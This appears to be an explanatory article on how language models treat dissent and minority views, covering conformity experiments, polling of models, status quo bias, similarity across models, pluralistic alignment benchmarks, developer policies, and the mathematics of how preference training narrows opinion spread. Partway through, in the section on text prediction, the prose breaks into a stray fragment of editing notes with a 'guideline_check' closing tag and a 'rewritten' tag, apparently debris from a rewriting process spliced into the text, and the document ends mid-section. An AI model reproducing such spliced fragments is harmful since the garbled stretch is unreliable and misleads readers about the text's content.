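# How AI Systems Handle Dissent, Diverse Perspectives and Uncertainty in Deliberation

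## Dissent in groups, and the parts language models play in deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons and may revise their views before the group reaches a judgment. It takes place in juries, hiring committees, hospital boards and the citizens' assemblies that some governments convene on questions such as climate policy. Dissent means stating a view that differs from the one most of the group has stated. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in deliberation by arguing with one another over a problem, standing in for people in simulated discussions, and summarising or steering discussions among real people. In each of these uses, it matters what happens to the minority view, which is the view fewer members hold, whether or not it is correct.

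Minority views matter partly because the majority may be wrong. Hastie (2016) contrasts two ways a group can come to be accurate: independent errors cancel when the group combines its members' judgments, or members pool what they know and reason about it. The first way depends on members judging independently. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently and then vote, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first speaker, the figure falls back to 70%, yet the group looks more certain because it is unanimous. Pooling fails when members keep quiet, because the facts they hold back are left out of the discussion.

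The other reason to hear dissent is that people have a claim to be heard on rules they must live under, even when they aren't correcting a mistake. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over donor kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system was based on time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. After years of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables replaced it. The expected-years rule may have done exactly what its designers intended, but an older patient who objected to it still had a claim to a hearing because the rule would affect them.

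Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put this claim in terms of equality, saying that every participant should have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard. They add a separate, empirical claim that citizens more readily accept an outcome they dislike when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. But acceptance can't show whether the group gave people what it owed them, because people might become more accepting after a sham hearing or stay just as angry after a real one.

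### What happens to dissenters in human groups

Many experiments on group pressure among language models borrow their design from 1950s psychology. In Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male college students sat together, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a line on another card. Only one of the students was a real subject. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials, and the subject, seated near the end of the row, heard nearly all of them before answering. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. People judging alone make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices.

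Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. With one truthful ally, they erred about a quarter as often. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, while some yielded almost every time. *Conformity* here means moving one's stated answer towards that of the other participants. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology retells its classic studies, objects to the lesson, easily drawn from Asch, that everybody conforms. It counts about 68% of the answers under pressure as independent, and Asch's own figure implies 63%, so most answers were right by either count.

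The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid subjects for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%, which suggests that some of the yielding was politeness that people gave up for money, but much of it was not.

When Asch interviewed the subjects who had yielded, they gave quite different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Some didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard named the two pressures at work, which a person can feel separately. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations. Informational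 influence is pressure to accept other people's answers as evidence about the world.

To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard put subjects behind partitions and had them answer by pressing a button. Over two series of 18 judgments, subjects who sat face to face with the majority averaged 7.08 errors in its direction, and those behind partitions averaged 5.92. This difference is modest, though many subjects had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. When the experimenters told subjects behind partitions that they formed a team, and promised theatre tickets to the teams with the fewest errors, the average rose from 5.92 to 12.47, even though every copied mistake hurt the team's chances. When subjects in the face-to-face setting first wrote their own answer on a sheet that nobody would collect, the average fell from 7.08 to 1.67.

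The same public answer can come from a person who has changed their mind or from one who has not. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, revisits a 1950s model built on this difference. *Compliance* is going along to win approval or avoid punishment, and it lasts only while the other party can observe it. *Internalisation* is adopting a position because it fits one's own values, and it lasts even when nobody is observing. Kelman placed *identification* between them, as it depends on a relationship with the source staying in mind. In a 1958 test, Black college freshmen heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision. Some heard a speaker with power over rewards, and others heard an attractive speaker or a credible one. The students then filled in three questionnaires, with the speaker observing only one. Those who had heard the powerful speaker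 agreed with the speaker only on the observed questionnaire, while those who had heard the credible speaker agreed on all three.

Researchers who study language models borrow Kelman's logic. They ask a model the question again in a separate query hidden from the rest of the group, and call the result its private answer. This measurement doesn't prove that the model believes anything.

### How a minority moves a majority

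A minority can also influence a majority. In 1969 Moscovici et al. reversed Asch's arrangement by having two accomplices in a group of six call a series of blue slides green. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, reports that 32% of the real participants called a slide green at least once when the accomplices did so every time. The share was 8% when the accomplices wavered and under 1% without accomplices. The 32% is not directly comparable to Asch's similar figure, because it counts people and his counts answers. The teaching page *Moscovici et al. (1969)* reports that only 8.42% of answers were green, so the consistent minority had a much smaller effect than Asch's unanimous majority.

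Moscovici's explanation, conversion theory, is that majorities and minorities prompt different kinds of thinking. People who disagree with a majority compare answers and wonder why theirs is different. When a minority holds firm, they look again at the object itself to find what the minority might be seeing. They avoid agreeing with the minority in public, because that would make them deviants too, but their private judgment may shift.

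Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tested this with afterimages. A person who has stared at blue sees yellow-orange on a white screen, and a person who has stared at green sees red-purple. An accomplice called a blue slide green. Some subjects were told that 82% of earlier participants had also seen green, which put the accomplice in the majority, and others that only 18% had, which put the accomplice in the minority. Only about five subjects called the slide green aloud. Yet the afterimages reported by the 18% group shifted towards red-purple, most clearly after the accomplice had left the room. The 82% group showed no such shift. The evidence is thin, with 18 people in each condition, and Moscovici and Personnaz described the phenomenon as "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

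The wider literature supports a weaker version of this claim. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, summarise a synthesis of studies that compared the influence of majorities and minorities. Majorities had more influence on what people said in public, and on what they said in private when asked directly. On indirect private measures, where people hardly noticed that an answer might align them with a deviant minority, minorities had as much influence as majorities, but no more.

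### When nobody knows there is anything to dissent from

Groups also go wrong when, unlike Asch's subjects, no member can see the right answer alone. In a *hidden profile* task, members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. For example, a committee of three must choose between two candidates. Candidate B has four merits, and all three members know all four. Candidate A has six, but each member knows only two of them, and no two members know the same ones. Every member arrives preferring B by four merits to two, but if they pool what they know, A wins by six to four.

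*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the task with a simulated political caucus, in which members read partial descriptions slanted against the best candidate. Stasser and Titus proposed that discussion tends to dwell on facts that everyone already has and on facts that support what members already prefer. Shared facts are more likely to come up by chance alone. In a group of three, if each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all three comes up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

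*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) studied three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. A group can neglect unshared information and decide badly even when nobody is under pressure to agree. In such a group, everyone agrees from the start, and the member with the decisive fact does not know that it is decisive.

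### How a language model comes to take part

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developers run it over a very large amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. To produce text, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. At this stage it is called a *base model*. Given the opening of a letter to a newspaper about the voting age, it will continue the letter, arguing for or against a change, roughly as letter writers do.

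Preference training turns the base model into an assistant. People or other models compare responses and mark the better ones, and the developers adjust the model to produce more responses like those. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model's habits in an argument therefore come from both what people have written and what raters preferred.

A *multi-agent discussion* runs several instances of such models, often copies of the same one. Typically, each instance first answers a question alone. The software then adds the other instances' answers to its input and asks for a reply, in which the instance may keep or change its answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until all the answers match. An instance receives the discussion only as text in its input, so an experimenter can control exactly which opinions reach it, as Asch did by using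 a roomful of accomplices.

Models can fill five roles in deliberation, and the differences matter for dissent. As an *agent*, a model represents nobody. For example, three instances might check a medical diagnosis by criticising one another's answers. As a *simulated person*, it stands in for a particular person or a type of person. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with one simulated person for each real participant, starting from the answer that participant had given beforehand. Dropping a good answer spoils the decision in either role, but when a simulated person does it, the simulation also gives a false picture of how people behave.

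In the other roles, a model works among real people. A *summariser or mediator* writes text meant to represent the group's views, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does when it drafts a statement of common ground from participants' written opinions. A *facilitator* manages the exchange and leaves the conclusion to the participants. It might suggest another wording for an insult in a draft comment, which Enríquez and colleagues want it to do without suppressing the underlying disagreement. A *delegate* acts in a person's place. For example, a model might learn from a resident's past answers and then vote on forty budget proposals that the resident never read. A delegate can use the same technique as a simulated person, but its answers count towards the actual decision. Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI out of formal decisions of this kind because they think the benefits of deliberation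 come from people doing it themselves.

### Voiced, weighed, represented

Saying that a discussion "included" minority views could mean any of three things. Suppose a panel of ten discusses the kidney rule and one member, aged 70, thinks it unfair to the old. The view is *voiced* if that member states it. It is *weighed* if the others consider it as a reason, whether or not they agree. It is *represented* if it appears in the result, as a change to the rule or as a recorded objection.

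The panel can easily do some of these and not others. It can hear the objection and move on without considering it. It can argue the point at length, reject it for decent reasons and then publish a report that never mentions it. Or it can report that some members had concerns about age when nobody discussed them. The human experiments also differ in where the process failed. The subjects who yielded in Asch's experiments never voiced what they saw. The committee with the hidden profile never voices the facts that would decide the matter. Moscovici's accomplices gave their odd answer at every slide, and if conversion theory is right, the other participants considered it but kept it out of their own answers.

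Voicing, weighing and representation each need different evidence. A transcript is enough to show whether anyone voiced an objection. To judge whether the group weighed it, an observer can look for replies that address the objection, or for private answers that shift afterwards, though neither is conclusive. Checking representation means comparing the final text or vote with what the members thought.

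Whether a group should end in agreement depends on the question. When the question has a factual answer and the evidence is good, deliberation is meant to produce agreement, and a member who holds out after seeing the evidence is being stubborn. Even then, agreement doesn't reliably show that the group is right. The puzzle in Shao's study has a correct answer, and by one way of scoring, 24 of the 100 human groups finished unanimous, with 11 choosing the right answer and 13 a wrong one.

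On a contested question of value, convergence may be the failure. Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects political questions, such as whether the Swiss federal government should have more power, after the accomplices had answered. The conformity rate was 38%, though the subjects had heard only answers, not arguments. Such agreement is little evidence of the policy's merits. The kidney case did require a single rule, since each organ can go to only one patient. But patients, doctors and the elderly didn't have to agree on what is fair between old and young, and a summary presenting them as agreed would probably have misdescribed them.

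## Which viewpoints a model gives when asked about contested questions

A group's conclusion depends partly on its members' views before the discussion. If every model in a discussion starts with the same answer, there is no dissenter for the others to pressure. Researchers therefore study the answers a single model gives to contested questions on its own.

### Polling a language model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, on topics from abortion to automation. They put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, and compared the answers with those of the Americans Pew had polled.

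A model assigns a probability to every option in a survey question, where a person would pick just one. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability that the model's next word would be "A", "B", "C" or "D", dropped the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. This gave them a distribution of answers for each model, which they could compare with the distribution among all respondents or within any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

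The comparison has to respect the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", though neither matches. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one spread into the other. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for each question is:

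alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

They averaged this over all the questions, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while a model puts all its probability on the first. To match the people, 30% of the probability must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, for a distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. It is below 1 even though the model gives the most popular answer, because the model puts no probability on the options that the other 60% of people chose.

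On this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal respondents about equally well, at 0.772 and 0.768. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well, at 0.661 and 0.711, and the drop was larger for very conservative respondents.

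The main reason was that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, for example. Its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates, so a test that looked only at its top answer would have rated it highly representative of Democrats, even though it left out Democrats who disagree with their party. (The next section explains how training narrows the spread.) Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little, but by about the same amount for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained. The lean was also not uniform, since text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

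### Three different majorities

A model that gives "the majority view" might be following the majority of the population, of its training text, or of the raters who compared responses during preference training. Polls measure the population's majority view. The training text overrepresents people who write a lot online, and its majority view may be out of date. The raters can differ from both the public and the people who write online.

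Santurkar and colleagues found signs of the last two. The base models resembled one another and best matched moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic respondents, perhaps because they had all learned from similar pools of internet writers. OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched liberal, educated and well-off respondents. This roughly fits the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI had not published who rated responses for its commercial models. Raters also can't fully explain why the feedback-trained models matched older people poorly, because the base models, which had no raters, matched them poorly too.

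Even a perfect match with the population would not always be desirable, because it would reproduce the public's prejudices. A single distribution of answers also cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues therefore offered their scores as a way to identify groups whose views a model leaves out, and warned developers against simply maximising them.

Studies of newer models tend to be narrower, and several deal only with climate change. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, a 2025 paper, found that models compress the range of opinion, overestimating concern among less concerned groups and underestimating it among more concerned ones. Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, compared models' answer probabilities with an international survey, the People's Climate Vote 2024,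 and found no significant bias towards specific demographic groups. Both findings can be true, since a model can understate the differences between groups without favouring any of them. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues wrote that there was still little systematic evidence on the environmental attitudes in models' output.

Compression would matter most where institutions use models to read people's opinions for them. The 2025 paper on American climate opinions reports that at least seven US federal agencies were using AI tools to analyse public comments by 2024. If such a tool understates a group's objection, officials may never learn how strong it was.

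### Multiple choice and free text

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and critics doubt that the answers reveal much about ordinary use. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Röttger and colleagues, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. The quiz offers four answers, none of them neutral. Models that were forced to choose one gave substantively different answers from the ones they gave in free text. For example, a model might choose "agree" for a proposition about the economy, but write a balanced response when a user raises the same subject.

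*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) responds to part of this criticism by reporting repeated tests with random text placed before and after each question. The scores varied by a median of only 8.03%, so the answers are not random. But the paper concedes that forcing a choice may distort them, and recommends studying the dominant viewpoints in long, open-ended responses. The response on randomness is fair, but a test can give consistent scores and still measure something that users never see.

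Later studies changed the format. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) let models decline to answer but offered no middle option, because people choose "maybe" both when they hold a moderate view and when they are undecided. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) varied the wording of questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and used software to classify the position each free-text response took. It found a slight lean to the left.

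How much the objection matters depends on the model's role. A delegate voting on forty budget proposals and an agent whose group needs one final answer both have to choose. Forced-choice results are close to the behaviour that matters in these roles. For a model that summarises a debate or explains an issue to citizens, free-text answers are better evidence.

### The policy already in place

A model's answer can also depend on which option the question presents as the status quo. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of their prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second,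 the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers built 24 scenarios like this one by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once with the plan as a new initiative and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses, which a separate AI model sorted into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear". The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

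ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares similar cases. The size of the effect is easier to judge from the percentages.

Some of this may come from a habit of answering "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how models and people responded to moral dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. The models also leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, while the human participants showed no such pattern. In the wind-turbine example, both of the chatbot's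 replies amount to "no". However, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes the models it covers as answering "yes" to 70% of existing plans. If "yes" in those prompts meant keeping the existing plan, a habit of saying "no" can't explain the result.

Favouring what exists can be reasonable, because an existing rule may have survived earlier criticism and change has drawbacks. Wynes thinks the tendency could be good in areas such as proven medical advice, and the chatbots' recipes and home-heating advice showed no strong sign of it. But people who dissent from a policy are often asking for a change, as the critics of the kidney formula were. If the finding carries over to cases like theirs, a panel that asks a chatbot whether to keep the old formula will get a more favourable answer than one that asks whether to adopt the same formula. This lean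 doesn't follow any of the three majorities, because the prompt includes what is in force but not how many people support it.

In the same study, a chatbot recommends electric cars more often to a user in Norway, where they sell very well, than to one in Canada. In both countries, though, it recommends them less often than people buy them. This suggests a gap between the training text and the population, possibly because much of the text is older than the current market.

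### Whether different models give different answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a group trying to avoid one model's lean may not gain much variety by using models from several companies. The researchers had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, were based on what real users had asked chatbots. Software converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could score how similar any two responses were.

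When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. Few of these requests resemble a political dispute, so the study is only indirect evidence about contested questions. It is still relevant to how much a group of models gains by voting, because models with similar training may make the same mistake without seeing one another's answers.

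Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other simply because both are metaphors about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain the whole effect. Nobody has yet compared the models' similarity with that of people's answers to the same prompts. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* grants part of the objection, calling its comparison with random pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale".

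The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer comparisons, mostly from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the alternatives exist and that suitable prompting brings out more of them. However, a group that asks its question without such prompting would still get the same idea in about four out of five responses.

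Using a model to choose among the answers may not help either. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred responses and compared them with scores from automated raters. The automated scores followed the human average less closely on responses people disagreed about.

### Covering the range of views in one answer

One model could still serve a divided group well if its answer presented the range of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims that people tend to confuse. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* if the distribution of its answers matches that of a given population, which is what the survey method tests. It is *steerable* if it can faithfully take a particular perspective on request. It is *Overton-pluralistic* if it presents all the reasonable answers together, a term named after the Overton window, the range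 of positions that a public considers acceptable.

The difference matters a lot to small minorities. Suppose 3% of residents want to close a road to all traffic. A distributionally pluralistic model would give that view in about 3% of its responses, so most users would never see it. An Overton-pluralistic model would include it every time, if someone had judged it reasonable.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, proposes scoring answers to contested questions on two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the views people actually hold that appear in the answer. *Validity* is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold five views on a question and a model lists four, three of which are among those five, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Developers need both measures because a model could raise its coverage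 by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody supports.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks that measure coverage. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, relies on human judgments of whether a response represents a viewpoint. PluralEval, by Mundada and colleagues, starts from existing human discussions. It extracts the separate opinions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups a response expresses. This makes testing cheaper, but it can't detect when a response omits an opinion that nobody voiced in the original discussion, and the judging model may itself overlook some opinions.

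*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites an OvertonBench result that coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. For example, the answer "there are strong feelings on both sides, and it depends on your values" is neutral but leaves out what anyone thinks and why.

### What developers ask their models to do

Two major developers have published rules on how their models should handle contested questions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, says that by default its model Claude should give balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. It should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". One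 reason Anthropic gives for its rules is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make opinion more uniform. Businesses that build on Claude can change the political defaults, within limits.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 revision has a section called "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the section's central idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes a passage instructing models not to avoid topics in ways that could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective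 point of view as a user-level rule, meaning a default that users can override.

Both companies leave the model to make the hardest judgment, which is whether a consensus exists, or whether a viewpoint is "significant" and its sources "reliable". These conditions sensibly keep a flat-earth theory out of a geography answer. But they could also exclude the kind of complaint that deliberation is supposed to bring out, such as one that a few hundred tenants share but no newspaper or academic has written about.

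Few public tests check whether models follow these rules. OpenAI has published its own, which, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, checks whether ChatGPT talks as if it had personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers only one side of a contested topic. The article objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended, for example in its models' system cards. A test for one-sidedness or a comparison of left with right might miss the pattern in the status quo study, because a chatbot could treat both camps alike and still favour whichever policy is in force.

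## How training turns a spread of opinion into one typical answer

Base models usually spread their probability over several answers to a survey question, while feedback-trained models such as text-davinci-003 tend to concentrate it on one. Much of the difference comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and part of it follows from the mathematics of the usual method.

### Why predicting text preserves rare views

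During text prediction, developers score a model by the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability was high and large when it was close to zero.

Suppose 3% of letters about a road ask the council to close it to all traffic, and each letter's position is a single word. A model that gives closure a probability of 3% has an average loss of 0.135. A model that gives it 0.1% does slightly better on the other letters but much worse on the 3%, for an average loss of 0.208. The average loss is lowest when the probability equals the share of letters, so dropping the rare view increases it. Sampling 100 letters from the first model will produce about three that call for closure, while always taking its most probable position will produce none.

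text's source and has been removed.
- Mirrored pairs: "among the letters, not among residents" is now one normal clause.
- Ending: it closes on the cited finding, not a punchy line.
- The example sentence was already plain, so it is unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The model copies the mix of views in the letters, which can differ from the mix among residents. If people who want the road closed are 3% of residents but write 20% of the letters, the model will give their view about 20% of the time. The copy is also imperfect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as only "somewhat" matching the opinions in their training data.

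In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions in three families, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They used seven sets of questions with a known spread of answers, most of them from people, and measured how far each model was from that spread using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The assistant was further from the known spread than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. On one set of international survey questions, the divergence was 0.094 for Gemma's base model and 0.270 for its assistant, compared with 0.108 and 0.163 for Llama.

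The assistants were also often worse at picking up a new pattern from examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers. This matters when models are used to simulate people. But developers have good reason to train beyond the base model. When Sorensen and colleagues gave base models only a description of the task, about half of the probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

### From raters' choices to a reward

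Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. To turn raters' choices between pairs of responses into something a model can maximise, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r, its reward:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

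Rearranging this gives the gap between the two rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters split evenly between responses A and B, the gap between the two scores is zero. If they prefer A by 60 to 40, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such scores for responses that no rater has seen.

They then train the language model to earn a high average reward. If they did nothing else, the slightest majority would settle the matter. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine raters who prefer one response by 51% to 49%. A model that maximises the average reward will give that response every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage:

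average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the responses the new model gives. A larger β holds the new model closer to the old one. The best possible trade-off has a simple form, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

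When there are only two possible answers, A and B, shifting a little probability from B to A raises the average reward at the rate r(A) − r(B), and raises the penalty at β times the difference between A's new and old log-odds. At the optimum the two rates are equal, so A's new odds are its old odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

### What happens to a 60 to 40 split

When raters prefer A by 60 to 40, that multiplier is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of A, and B makes up 40% of the outputs. If β is 0.1, the same 60 to 40 preference produces odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and B falls to about 1.7%.

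| β | B's share if it starts at 50% | B's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, where raters split 80 to 20 and β is 0.1, the model gives the minority's answer 0.0001% of the time.

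These figures are hypothetical and are based on the assumptions that only two answers exist, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, which leaves B with a larger share.

Xiao and colleagues stress a separate problem, shown in the last column of the table. Even at β = 1, the result matches the raters only if the reference model started out neutral. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the reference model gives one of the two answers practically no chance, and no finite reward can make it likely again. When they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the reference model very often favoured one of the pair almost completely. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because a model can still express a view in other words when one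 particular text has almost no chance. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that much of the imbalance comes from length, since a longer text is less probable than a short one whatever it argues.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula supports the second account, because removing the penalty makes the collapse total. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty both keeps the outputs varied and keeps them close to the reference model, so developers who lower β to let the model learn more from raters also lose variety.

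Amplifying the majority view is sometimes useful, because raters make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that most of this disagreement may have been random. If 60% of raters chose the correct date of a treaty, a model that gives that date nearly every time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But if raters split 60 to 40 on whether old and young patients should have equal claims to a kidney, a model trained the same way would almost never give the view that 40% of them hold.

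### Narrowing that starts before preference training

The formula can't explain all of the narrowing, because some of it happens earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (a method that learns from raters' choices without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it in preference optimisation. The tasks included summaries, mathematics and code, so the result is weak evidence about political opinions, but it shows that the choice of example answers can matter as much as the raters.

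*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease the diversity of a model's responses, and that some models start out more varied than the human text they should match. It also cites evidence that when two responses are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias toward conventional responses, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

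### One reward for raters who disagree

If raters split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, every rater might lean slightly towards A, or 60% might always want A while 40% always want B. The Bradley-Terry model and the reward that developers derive from it treat the two cases alike.

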